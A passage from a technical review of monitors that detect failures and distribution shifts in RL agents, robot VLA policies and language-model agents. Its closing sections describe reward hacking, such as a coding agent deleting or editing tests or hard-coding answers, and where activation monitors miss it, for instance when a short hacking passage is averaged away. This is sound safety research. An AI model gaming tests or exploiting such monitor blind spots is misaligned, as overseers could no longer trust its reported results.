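| Quadruped: joints become much stiffer | 113; 0.51 | 53; 0.42 | 103; 0.49 |

The KL method had the best or joint best AUROC on 32 of the 41 changes. Zollicoffer and colleagues computed the AUROC without the moving limit, so it evaluates the surprise score alone. Only the delays and false-positive rates test the limit.

The method did worst with changes to the physics that barely alter any individual image. For the quadruped with stiffer joints, its AUROC was close to chance, and so was every other method's. RIQN had a higher AUROC for weak image noise on all four simulated bodies and for both heavier poles on the cart. Its short delays on the cart are less impressive, because a detector that went off at random on 68% of steps would have an average delay of under two steps.

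Some of the KL method's immediate detections also need careful interpretation. At the first step the history is still empty, so there is no margin between the two sides of the inequality. The changes to limb length took effect at step 1, when the margin may still have been small, and the method detected both of those changes to the walking robot at once. The heavier poles also appeared at step 1 but took about 50 steps to detect, so a change at that step doesn't always trigger an immediate alarm. Still, a comparison with the first steps of normal episodes would show how much of the walker result comes from the change.

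Zollicoffer and colleagues also plotted surprise against the entropy of the policy's action probabilities and found only a weak relationship, whether or not the monitor had raised an alarm. An agent can therefore be just as decisive when its world model's predictions fail as when they hold, which fits the poor results of policy entropy as an anomaly score in CoinRun.

Other world models gave mixed results in Freeway. With a transformer-based model, the KL method's average delay rose to between 3 and 13 steps and its AUROC fell to between 0.68 and 0.88. A diffusion-based model generates images directly and has no latent estimates to compare, so the researchers used the pixel comparison instead. It detected all three changes almost immediately.

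### Randomness and gaps in experience

Zollicoffer and colleagues prove their inequality by assuming that the model is correctly specified and that surprise is exactly zero after training. Zero surprise would mean that images never add any information to the history, which is impossible in a world with any randomness. They acknowledge that the rule is an approximation and that some violations may come from the mathematics of the KL divergence rather than a real change.

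The rule can raise false alarms when a rare outcome occurs, even if that outcome was part of training. Suppose a robot moves among ten squares, the image always shows exactly where it is, and the model's probabilities are all correct. An observer without the history would consider each square equally likely, so the rule raises an alarm whenever the robot's actual square had a probability below 10% given the history. If a move succeeds 95% of the time, a successful move has a surprise of 0.05, well under the limit of 2.30. In the other 5% of cases, the robot slips onto a particular neighbouring square, and the surprise is 3.00. Because slipping was part of training, the monitor would raise false alarms on 5% of moves even with a perfect model.

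Pure noise is less of a problem. If the image also shows the roll of a fair die, which can't be predicted from any history, the surprise rises by $\ln 6$, or 1.79, at every step. A fixed threshold of 1 would trigger constantly, but the limit also rises by 1.79, because an observer without a history can't predict the die either. However, the monitor would miss a die that started to land on six every time, as long as the model still gave each face a probability of 1/6. Each six would have the same surprise as before, so the change would be visible only over many rolls.

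A world model also learns only from what its agent encounters. In one grid-world test, an agent had always gone through a door from left to right and had hardly ever seen the back of it. When the agent started on the other side, the monitor flagged the unfamiliar view instead of the change the researchers had made, a goal that no longer worked. The monitor's accuracy rose from 49% to 91% after training from both sides. The first monitor had correctly detected a view that was new to the agent, though an operator would probably have called this a false alarm.

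### Surprise is not the same as danger

In Freeway, the KL method detected cars that were recoloured black as quickly as it detected invisible ones. Other world models also react to changes in appearance. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compared two models' surprise when an object jumped to an impossible position and when something only changed colour. In a task with two rooms, one model's surprise was 7.5 times as high for the jump as for the colour change, but the other's was only 1.3 times as high. An operator who saw only the second model's score could hardly tell a colour change from an impossible jump.

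A shift can also make the goal wrong while every prediction stays correct. If the warehouse robot's world model accurately predicts each corridor on the way to the old loading bay, surprise stays low. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a system for monitoring AI risk, makes the general point that a harmful interaction may be statistically unsurprising. DreamerV2 also predicts rewards, so a missing delivery reward would contradict its prediction, but only if someone still measures the reward after deployment.

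### Feeding the predicted frame to the policy

An earlier method ignores changes that don't affect the agent's decision. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) trains a separate network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. It then gives the policy both the predicted and the observed frame, and sums the absolute differences between the resulting action probabilities. If the policy moves up with 90% probability on the predicted frame and 20% on the observed one, and otherwise moves down, the score is $0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4$ out of a maximum of 2.

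Lin and colleagues tested this on five Atari games, with three kinds of adversarial perturbation applied to half of the steps. They counted only attacks that changed the action, and their method compared favourably with three detectors that examine one input at a time. The agent could also act on the predicted frame during an attack, which preserved much of its score. In Pong, detection improved as the frame predictor became more accurate. The attackers didn't know about the defence, and the researchers left open whether it would withstand attackers who did.

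This score depends on the policy's outputs, so it misses changes that don't affect them. An agent that ignores the coin will run right on both frames, even if the predictor put the coin somewhere else.

### Novelty detectors for planners

Surprise can be computed only after the next image arrives. But a planner uses a world model to compare actions before taking any of them, so it needs a warning signal that can be computed from the predictions alone.

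Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, attached an autoencoder, trained on the latent states of the training images, to a planner for a simulated robot arm. The planner samples many sequences of actions and prefers those with a low cost,

$$L = L_{\text{goal}} + w\sum_i L_{\text{rec}}(z_i),$$

where $L_{\text{goal}}$ is the distance between the last predicted state and the goal, $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error of each predicted state, and $w$ sets the weight of novelty. With the best weight for each task, the final distance from the goal fell by 7% for pushing small particles, 27% for a rope and 42% for a cloth. But each average covers only five scenes, and a weight of 0.125, the best for the rope, made the particle task worse. The penalty also steers the robot away from unfamiliar states that would have been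 useful. The study measured better plans and didn't test an alarm.

A deeper weakness of detectors that examine only predicted states is that a state can look familiar because the prediction is wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated car. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one of two hazards. When the model simulated the car driving into that hazard, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image.

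Seo and colleagues therefore score the transition, using several networks that each predict a distribution $p_k$ for the next latent state:

$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k),$$

where $H$ is a form of entropy. If four networks all give a falling block an even chance of landing left or right, both terms are 0.69 and the score is 0. The outcome is random, but the networks agree about it. If two are certain of left and two of right, the first term is still 0.69 and the second is 0, so the score is 0.69. This separates a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness, which surprise alone doesn't do. When the score is too high, a safety filter can replace the robot's action.

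Disagreement fails if all the networks make the same mistake. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, on collision-free drives around an obstacle. Close to the obstacle, the data contained many positions but little variety in steering, because only some steering commands were safe there. The model learned to respond too weakly to steering in that area, so a dangerous command produced nearly the same predicted state as a safe one. As Yu and colleagues moved the commands further from those in the data, the average distance of the predicted states from familiar ones stayed below the alarm threshold, and in some cases the disagreement between networks fell.

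To fix this, they penalize the model during training if its predictions respond too little to the controls in situations that the training data covers well. This improved detection in simulation and on a real robot. Without the penalty, the error should still show up as surprise when the next image arrives, but only after the car has turned.

### Do latent states keep what policy features drop?

Latent states probably keep details that the policy doesn't need, at least in world models that reconstruct images. DreamerV2's world model stays fixed while the policy learns from it, so the policy's training can't remove details from the latent states. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image-reconstruction error from shaping those states, scores fell on 51 of 55 games. Stopping the reward-prediction error lowered scores on 22 games and raised them on 15. *Latent State Design for World Models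 under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that a latent state trained only for reconstruction may preserve irrelevant detail, while one trained to predict rewards is better at preserving what matters for planning.

These training objectives suggest that latent states would retain something like the moved coin, but this is still a conjecture. None of these studies compared latent states with the policy's activations on a shift that the policy ignores. DreamerV2 would suit such a test because its agent contains both. A researcher could train it on CoinRun with the coin always at the end, then probe the latent states and the policy's penultimate layer for a coin in the middle of a level.

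The result might depend on the size of the coin. DreamerV2 did unusually badly at Video Pinball, where the ball occupies a single pixel. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the ball contributed too little to an error averaged over the whole image for the model to learn to represent it. Even if the latent states represent the coin, new obstacles scroll into view throughout a CoinRun level, so the surprise from a misplaced coin could be hard to distinguish from the surprise from ordinary scenery.

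## Detecting failures from the internal features of robot policies

Much of the recent work on monitoring a policy's features concerns robots that run on vision-language-action models (VLAs). To build a VLA, developers usually start with a model that relates images to text, add a component that outputs robot commands, and train the network on recordings of robots doing tasks. The VLA receives camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current pose. It outputs an action chunk, a list of commands for the next $H$ time steps. The robot carries out the first $R$ commands, takes new images and computes a new chunk. If $H$ is 20 and $R$ is 10, the second half of each chunk covers the same ten steps as the first half of the next one.

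Vision-language-action models (VLAs) fail often enough to need a monitor. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates of 80–90% on tasks seen in training and 30–60% on new ones.

Most VLAs learn mainly by imitation, in which the network is trained to reproduce the commands in recorded demonstrations without any reward, although some developers add reinforcement learning afterwards. The monitoring methods can also be applied to agents trained on reward, because those agents also have a last hidden layer, but the results may not transfer as well. A reward-trained agent makes mistakes during training and learns to recover from them, so the features that accompany a slip or a missed grasp may resemble ones from its training. An imitation policy's training includes few such moments if all its demonstrations succeeded, so its failures should stand out more. A VLA also starts with a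 vision system that was trained to relate whole images to text, so its features probably keep details, like the coin in CoinRun, that a small network trained only on reward may drop. Because imitation involves no proxy reward, these experiments can't show whether a monitor would detect reward hacking.

### Learning from failed runs

Gu and colleagues first plotted the last-layer features of the VLA $\pi_0$-FAST in two dimensions. Features from failing runs gathered in one region, even when the runs came from different tasks. In one run, the features moved into this region after the robot dropped a pot.

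They then trained a small network $g$ to recognize failing runs from the feature vector $e_t$ at each step. The simpler of their two detectors adds up its outputs over time:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau)),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1. If every step of a normal run adds 0.1 and every step of a failing run adds 0.6, the scores after 50 steps are 5 and 30. The other detector is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps instead of a running sum. Both have only one or two layers and add less than a millisecond to each decision. They need successful and failed runs for training, but only one label per run.

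The researchers tested the detectors on tasks left out of the detectors' training. In simulation, they left out three of the ten long tabletop tasks in LIBERO-10 and one in four of the SimplerEnv tasks. On a real Franka robot arm, they recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks and left out three of the tasks. The table gives the AUROC of the feed-forward detector and of a score based on the Mahalanobis distance. This score also uses failed runs, since it is the distance to the features of successful runs minus the distance to the features of failed runs.

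| VLA and test | SAFE, known tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Mahalanobis, known tasks | Mahalanobis, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| $\pi_0$ (reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, real robot | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

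The trained network performed better than the plain distance on new tasks in SimplerEnv and on the real robot, but not in every test. Results depended heavily on which tasks the researchers left out. For the Mahalanobis distance on new SimplerEnv tasks, the standard deviation across splits was 0.32. Entropy did poorly, as it had in CoinRun. On new tasks with OpenVLA, the two entropy scores had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53.

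The real-robot result is the most discouraging, because the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.64 when the tasks were new. Gu and colleagues suspect that the policy fails in too many different ways across the 13 tasks for the failures to share one region of feature space.

In the LIBERO simulations, a run stops when the robot succeeds, so failed runs last longest. A detector that only counted time steps would therefore have a perfect AUROC. To prevent this, the researchers scored all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

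A detector can also score better by recognizing tasks that the policy often fails. With $\pi_0$-FAST on LIBERO-10, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved and the score could reflect little besides the task and the starting scene. Such a warning may be useful, since some starts are harder than others, but it doesn't show that the features track how a run is going. The real-robot data are better evidence for that, because each task has as many failures as successes and recognizing the task gives no advantage. The AUROC on known tasks there was still 0.87.

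### Which steps of a failed run show the failure?

SAFE's training treats every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, training also raises the failure score for the grasp. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same run-level labels but lets the detector identify which steps matter.

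Their detector is a small recurrent network that gives each step a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1. One part of the training loss compares a failed run with a successful one:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\Bigr).$$

This part of the loss is zero once the highest score in the failed run exceeds the highest score in the successful run by the margin $m$, no matter when in the run that peak occurs. The other part treats the step with the sharpest rise in score as the start of the failure, and requires the average score from that step on to exceed the average before it by a second margin.

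Suppose a failed run has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, a successful run peaks at 0.4, and both margins are 0.5. The peaks differ by 0.4, so the first part of the loss is 0.1, and training will push the peaks further apart. The failed run's scores rise most sharply at the third step, averaging 0.15 before it and 0.75 from then on. That gap of 0.6 exceeds the margin, so the second part of the loss is zero. Training with a failure label on every step would instead push the first two scores towards 1.

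The method is somewhat circular because the detector's own scores determine where the failure starts, so an early mistake could reinforce itself. Park and colleagues compared the estimated start with human annotations. They report that the two were close and that training with the annotated start gave comparable results.

They tested the detector with OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, in two simulated benchmarks and on a real arm. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, was up to 11.7% higher than that of the best earlier trained classifier. Their results also confirm that a plain distance can transfer poorly to new tasks. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the Mahalanobis distance had a balanced accuracy of 0.67 on known tasks and 0.51 on new ones, where 0.5 is chance.

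### Features without failure data

Failed runs take time to collect and can damage the robot. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does not need them, because it fits a monitor to the same demonstrations used to fine-tune the VLA. It also needs some successful runs, but only to set the alarm thresholds.

Randomness inside the VLA complicates failure detection. Many VLAs produce actions by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a usable chunk of actions. At each step, the network uses the observation and the current numbers to compute the direction of the next adjustment. Its features therefore depend partly on the random starting numbers, so the same scene can produce different features each time.

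Seligmann and colleagues draw one set of random numbers, $a_0^*$, and always compute the monitored features with it:

$$f^*(o) = f(o,\, 0,\, a_0^*),$$

where $o$ is the observation and 0 marks the start of the flow. They chose the start because the chunk is pure noise at that point whatever the scene, so a fixed sample is always a normal input. Later in the process, a normal chunk for one scene could be abnormal for another. The calculation takes one extra pass through the network, which can run in parallel with the choice of action.

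In both VLAs they tested, the last layer has a separate vector of 1,024 features, called a token, for each command in the chunk. The monitor computes a mean $\mu_i$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ for each position $i$ in the chunk, and its anomaly score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$s_{\text{LLMD}}(o) = \max_{1 \le i \le H}\,(f^*(o)_i - \mu_i)^\top(\Sigma_i + \lambda I)^{-1}(f^*(o)_i - \mu_i).$$

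LLMD stands for last-layer Mahalanobis distance. The tiny constant $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible. MDX, the earlier method for agents with discrete actions, groups features by action and takes the smallest distance, whereas LLMD groups them by position in the chunk and takes the largest, so a single unusual token can trigger an alarm. If 19 tokens have squared distances of 1,000 and one has 3,000, the average is 1,100, but the score is 3,000.

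### When successive chunks disagree

A second score, action chunk consistency (ACC), uses only the commands. Where two successive chunks overlap, it compares what the VLA planned a moment ago with what it plans now:

$$\hat{s}_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{v_d}\left(\frac{1}{H-R}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\bigl|a^{t-1}_{R+i,d} - a^{t}_{i,d}\bigr|\right).$$

Here $a^{t-1}$ and $a^t$ are the old and new chunks, and the $D = 3$ dimensions are the coordinates of the robot's hand. The divisor $v_d$ is the range of positions the new chunk covers in dimension $d$ during the overlap. It has a small minimum so that the score doesn't become extremely large when the robot stands still.

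For example, the old chunk might place the hand at 10, 11 and 12 cm along one axis over the next three steps, and the new chunk at 10, 12 and 14 cm. The average disagreement is 1 cm and the new chunk covers 4 cm, so this axis contributes 0.25 before averaging over the three dimensions. If the new chunk covered only 1 cm, as in a delicate movement, the same disagreement would contribute 1.

A robot may change its plan once for a good reason, so the monitor smooths the ACC score, giving each new value a weight of 0.1 and the previous smoothed score a weight of 0.9. The smoothed score responds more slowly to changes. If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score needs seven chunks to pass 0.5, which is 70 time steps if the robot carries out ten commands per chunk. The complete monitor raises an alarm when either LLMD or the smoothed ACC score crosses its threshold.

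### Six tasks on a real robot

Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned two VLAs, $\pi_{0.5}$ with 3.6 billion parameters and X-VLA with 0.9 billion, on 100 demonstrations of each of six tasks. The robot had to stack two small blocks, put red cubes in a drawer, nest cups, move a carrot from pan to pot in a toy kitchen, balance one T-shaped object on another, and put a cup of a given colour in a toy mixer. They report roughly 80 test runs per task, though the appendix lists between 62 and 235. Some runs started from unfamiliar setups, such as blocks in new colours or a kitchen in a different place, but the task was always possible.

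They measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of failures the monitor catches. A perfect monitor scores 1, but an uninformative one scores about the share of runs that failed, so 0.95 is less impressive on a task where 79% of runs fail than on one where few do. In the table, the first number in each cell is for $\pi_{0.5}$ and the second is for X-VLA.

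| Task | Runs that failed | LLMD (features) | ACC (chunks) | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 44%; 54% | 0.73; 0.83 | 0.95; 0.92 | 0.81; 0.86 |
| Drawer | 28%; 29% | 0.69; 0.90 | 0.62; 0.83 | 0.68; 0.91 |
| Cups | 31%; 47% | 0.58; 0.78 | 0.60; 0.97 | 0.63; 0.93 |
| Kitchen | 53%; 45% | 0.62; 1.00 | 0.99; 1.00 | 0.74; 1.00 |
| T-shaped objects | 68%; 79% | 0.95; 0.97 | 0.95; 0.98 | 0.96; 0.98 |
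| Mixer | 36%; 66% | 0.77; 0.98 | 0.85; 0.97 | 0.79; 0.97 |

ACC did well where a struggling robot made fast, jerky movements, as in the block and kitchen tasks. LLMD tended to do better where the robot kept retrying the same movement or fell back on a default one that didn't fit the situation. In those cases, successive chunks can be perfectly consistent with each other.

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks, but in their results, adding the features to ACC can lower the average score. For $\pi_{0.5}$, ACC alone averages 0.83 over the six tasks and the combination 0.77, while for X-VLA the two are nearly equal. In LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with more than 2,300 runs in each of its four sets of tasks, ACC averages 0.75 and the combination 0.72 for $\pi_{0.5}$. Part of the loss may come from how the researchers merged the two scores for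 this metric, which they say is not optimal.

The features help more with detecting failures quickly. For X-VLA on the drawer task, the average detection time was about 27% of the episode for LLMD and 46% for ACC, counting missed failures as 100%. These percentages are the researchers' detection-time scores, 0.19 for LLMD and 0.33 for ACC, divided by the worst possible score of 0.71. The worst score is below 1 because the measure adds up the average detection time only over levels of precision above the failure rate.

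An alarm that goes off when either score is high also produces the false alarms of both. With $\pi_{0.5}$ on the drawer task, LLMD flagged 12% of successful runs and ACC flagged 25%, while the combination flagged 33%.

Further tests supported the choice of features. When LLMD used one shared mean and covariance for all positions in the chunk, its score for X-VLA in the kitchen fell from 1.00 to 0.67. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with either of two novelty detectors that need extra training did not improve early failure detection overall. One of these detectors dropped from 0.73 to 0.49 on $\pi_{0.5}$ when it was given features from every stage of the flow, computed with fresh random numbers. But even with fixed random numbers, the score depends on which ones are chosen. For $\pi_{0.5}$ in the kitchen, LLMD's 95% confidence interval over three choices of $a_0^*$ ran from 0.41 to 0.82.

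Several earlier detectors for robot policies must generate many chunks at each step. Seligmann and colleagues describe FIPER as combining the novelty of the observation with the entropy of the sampled chunks. Sentinel compares the distributions of overlapping chunks and also asks a vision-language model about the robot's progress. For $\pi_{0.5}$ on the mixer task, FIPER's entropy score achieved 0.93, against 0.79 for the combined monitor, but it needed 32 chunks per step and couldn't run in real time. The combined monitor slowed the VLAs by only 1–2%.

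### The case for using actions alone

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, argue that a VLA's internal features mix the appearance of the scene with the behaviour of the policy. A detector trained on such features may learn what failure looks like in particular scenes and then do badly on a new task. Their detector uses no features at all. One of its two main inputs is the mean squared difference between overlapping chunks, which is close to ACC. The other is the magnitude of the current chunk,

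$$\text{ACM}_t = \sqrt{\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\lVert a_{t+i|t}\rVert^2},$$

where $a_{t+i|t}$ is the command planned at step $t$ for step $t+i$. Large corrections often come before a failure.

This resembles half of VLA-FAIL, but the overall design is closer to SAFE, because ActProbe learns from failed runs.

| Detector | What it receives | What it learns from | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
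| SAFE | Last-layer features | Successful and failed runs | Known and new tasks |
| Hide-and-Seek | Hidden states that go with the actions | Successful and failed runs | Known and new tasks |
| VLA-FAIL | Last-layer features and overlapping chunks | Demonstrations, plus successful runs for thresholds | Known tasks, often with changed scenes |
| ActProbe | Overlapping chunks, their magnitude, elapsed time and the task description | Successful and failed runs | Known and new tasks |

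Huang and colleagues retrained SAFE on the same runs as ActProbe and compared how well the two detected failures in the first quarter of a run. On new tasks, ActProbe had the higher AUROC with all four VLAs: 0.71 against 0.59 for $\pi_0$, 0.74 against 0.68 for OpenVLA, 0.76 against 0.62 for GR00T, and 0.74 against 0.71 for $\pi_{0.5}$. On known tasks, the feed-forward SAFE detector did better in two of the five comparisons. These SAFE scores aren't comparable with those in Gu and colleagues' paper, which cover a longer part of each run.

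The results fit the claim that internal features transfer poorly, but ActProbe has advantages besides omitting them. It starts from a separate language model's numerical encoding of the task description. In a test with GR00T on five kinds of household task, ActProbe averaged 0.77 with the correct description, and SAFE averaged 0.66. Without any description, ActProbe averaged 0.67 and did clearly worse than SAFE on two of the five kinds, so much of its lead in this test depended on the description. Elapsed time could also help ActProbe. If successful runs stop early, a quarter of a successful run is shorter than a quarter of a failed one, and a detector that tracks elapsed time can use this difference unless the evaluation corrects for it.

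One advantage of commands is that different VLAs can share them. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on GR00T and applied it unchanged to $\pi_{0.5}$, where its AUROCs were between 0.58 and 0.70. A detector that uses internal features normally can't be transferred between networks this way.

Huang and colleagues also moved the detector from simulation to a real humanoid robot with two new tasks. ActProbe was right in 6 of 12 runs on one task and 5 of 12 on the other, while SAFE was right in 2 and 3. ActProbe did no better than the better of two trivial rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, which would have been right in at least 6 of 12 runs on each task, although Huang and colleagues present the result as successful transfer. SAFE was right in so much less than half of the runs that its main problem may have been its threshold rather than its features.

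Other experiments show that commands alone can be a poor guide. On new tasks with Gu and colleagues' real robot, a score based on disagreement between chunks had an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than chance, while SAFE had 0.64. Some of the failing runs ended with the robot frozen. A frozen robot may keep making the same plan, so its chunks agree and the score stays low. So whether features or commands work better seems to depend on how a policy tends to fail, and an engineer would have to look at some failures to find out.

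### Ending bad runs early in reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues also used ActProbe while fine-tuning GR00T with proximal policy optimization. The task was to move a bottle of salad dressing in simulation, and the reward came only at the end of a run. When ActProbe predicted failure with high confidence, the system stopped the run and started another. With three random seeds, GR00T reached the final success rate of standard training with 2.9 times fewer environment interactions.

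This experiment measured the speed of learning, so it provides little evidence of how well the detector would work on the finished policy. During fine-tuning, a run that ActProbe stops earns no reward, which discourages whatever actions triggered the detector. The policy might learn to avoid large or inconsistent commands even in runs that go wrong, which would make ActProbe less useful after deployment. Detectors that use internal features can instead become out of date, because each update to the network can change those features.

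### Unfamiliar situations that end well, familiar ones that don't

A general-purpose robot often encounters new rooms and instructions. Gu and colleagues object to detectors that treat every departure from past successes as a failure, because a VLA is supposed to handle some tasks it has never seen. LLMD would probably give a high score to any task missing from the demonstrations, even when the robot did it well. That may be acceptable for a robot that repeats six jobs, but hardly for one that gets new requests every day.

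Seligmann and colleagues' tests can't show how often treating unfamiliarity as a sign of failure would cause false alarms, because their VLAs usually failed from unfamiliar layouts and did much better from familiar ones. For example, if 10 of 50 familiar runs and 24 of 30 unfamiliar runs failed, a detector that flagged every unfamiliar layout and nothing else would catch 24 of the 34 failures, and 80% of its alarms would be correct. It would do this without any information about how a run was going. Scoring LLMD separately on familiar and unfamiliar layouts would show how much it detects beyond unfamiliarity.

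Failures can also happen in situations that look normal. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, OpenVLA missed its grasp and went on to the placing movement with an empty gripper. SAFE raised an alarm even though it had not been trained on that task, perhaps because missed grasps look alike across tasks and its training data included some. A monitor trained only on successful runs may not flag a smooth placing movement. Other runs failed only because time ran out, and human annotators saw no failure in them until the end.

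In the mixer task, a robot told to use the yellow cup might pick up the lilac one and place it perfectly. The demonstrations include both cups, so the robot's features and commands may both look normal. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instruction, and suggest adding a vision-language model to check whether the robot is doing the assigned task.

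## Activation monitors for language-model agents

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Viewed as a policy, its observation is all the text so far, including the user's request and any output from tools, and its action is the next token. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, then use reinforcement learning to increase the reward for whole answers. The reward can come from a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, from another language model, or from an automatic check such as software tests.

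Wang and colleagues give the usual objective when the reward comes from a network $r_\phi$ that learned human preferences:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_\phi(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this stage of training and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Strong optimization pushes the policy towards answers that were rare in the reward network's own training data, where its scores are least reliable.

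A language model keeps a vector of activations for each token, usually a few thousand numbers long, and updates it at every layer. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream. A robot policy may produce one feature vector per decision, but a 32-layer language model produces 16,000 vectors for a 500-token answer. A monitor therefore has to select some layers and combine the evidence from many tokens.

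The simplest way to do this is a linear probe. It works like the probe that could test for the coin in CoinRun, except that it averages the scores of all $n$ tokens' vectors $x_j$:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, doesn't need labelled examples. It converts an activation vector into a list of features, most of which are zero for any given token, and learns to reconstruct the original vector from them. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, but researchers hope each of the autoencoder's features will correspond to one recognizable concept. A probe can use these features as its input.

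### Telling a hacking model from an ordinary one

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used sparse autoencoders to look for reward hacking while a model was still generating text. They trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change the behaviour of a fixed model, for each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters (Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5). They trained the control adapter on ordinary instructions and answers, and the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of everyday tasks with answers that exploit the scoring method.

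The monitor uses activations from the model's last four layers. For each layer $\ell$, an autoencoder with 8,000 features processes every token's activations, principal component analysis reduces the number of dimensions, and a logistic regression estimates the probability $p_{t,\ell}$ that token $t$ came from the hack adapter. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and then over layers, and reports a hack if the result is at least 0.5. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the monitor uses only the reasoning tokens.

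Averaging token probabilities works best when hacking affects the whole answer. Suppose a monitor assigns a hacking probability of 0.95 to 20 tokens in a 200-token answer and 0.3 to the rest. The average is 0.365, so the monitor passes the answer even though a short passage looks very much like hacking.

To test the monitor on models not used to train it, Wilhelm and colleagues trained more adapters on mixtures of hacking and ordinary examples. GPT-4o labeled each answer as a hack or not. The table gives the monitor's F1 score against these labels. F1 combines precision and recall and is 1 when both are perfect.

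| Hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

These high F1 scores depend partly on how common hacks are. If GPT-4o called 80% of the answers hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89. For both Falcon and Qwen, the results at 10% and 90% are identical to three decimal places, which could be a coincidence in a small test set or a mistake. The monitor's average score is clearer evidence. It rose almost steadily with the share of hacking examples for Falcon and Llama, but less steadily for Qwen.

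How early a monitor could raise an alarm depended on the model. When the models wrote out their reasoning, Llama's scores started high and then fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Llama and Falcon adapters trained on 5% or 10% hacking examples tended to score higher when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly. The control adapters' scores stayed low.

The classifier's labels record which adapter wrote the text, not whether the text contained a hack. Because the two adapters learned from different datasets, the classifier may partly have learned to recognize their styles. All the tests used the same reward-hacking benchmark.

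According to the main text, the hack adapter was fine-tuned on examples, but according to an appendix, the fine-tuning used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs a reward for each answer. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. Either way, the researchers supplied the hacking examples, and a model that discovers a shortcut by itself might represent it differently.

### Shortcuts learned from reward

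A coding agent can discover shortcuts by trying different approaches and seeing which pass the tests. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a Qwen3-8B agent that writes a program, tests it and revises it, for up to three turns. In one version of the task, the agent can also edit the tests, so it can pass by deleting the one that exposes its bug.

Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 runs and labelled them according to whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as an altered test or a hard-coded answer. A language model labelled most of the runs, and a simple rule labelled the rest. Their best activation-only monitor scores each token using two layers and averages the eight highest scores, so hundreds of ordinary tokens don't dilute the signal from a brief shortcut. They computed the AUROC separately for each programming problem, because a monitor could otherwise do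 well by recognizing which problems are easy to cheat on.

| What the detector uses | All problems | Editable tests | Locked tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Both | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

Overall, activations were hardly better than the files alone, but activations are available before the files are complete. Three quarters of the way through the agent's last turn, the activation monitor already had an AUROC of 0.949.

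The choice of labels mattered more than the choice of input. Some detectors were trained with only successful shortcuts labeled as shortcuts. Failed attempts, such as deleting one failing test when another still fails, were labeled as normal. When the tests were editable, these detectors had AUROCs of only 0.13 to 0.65 for recognizing attempts, and most of them tended to rank attempts as less suspicious than honest work.

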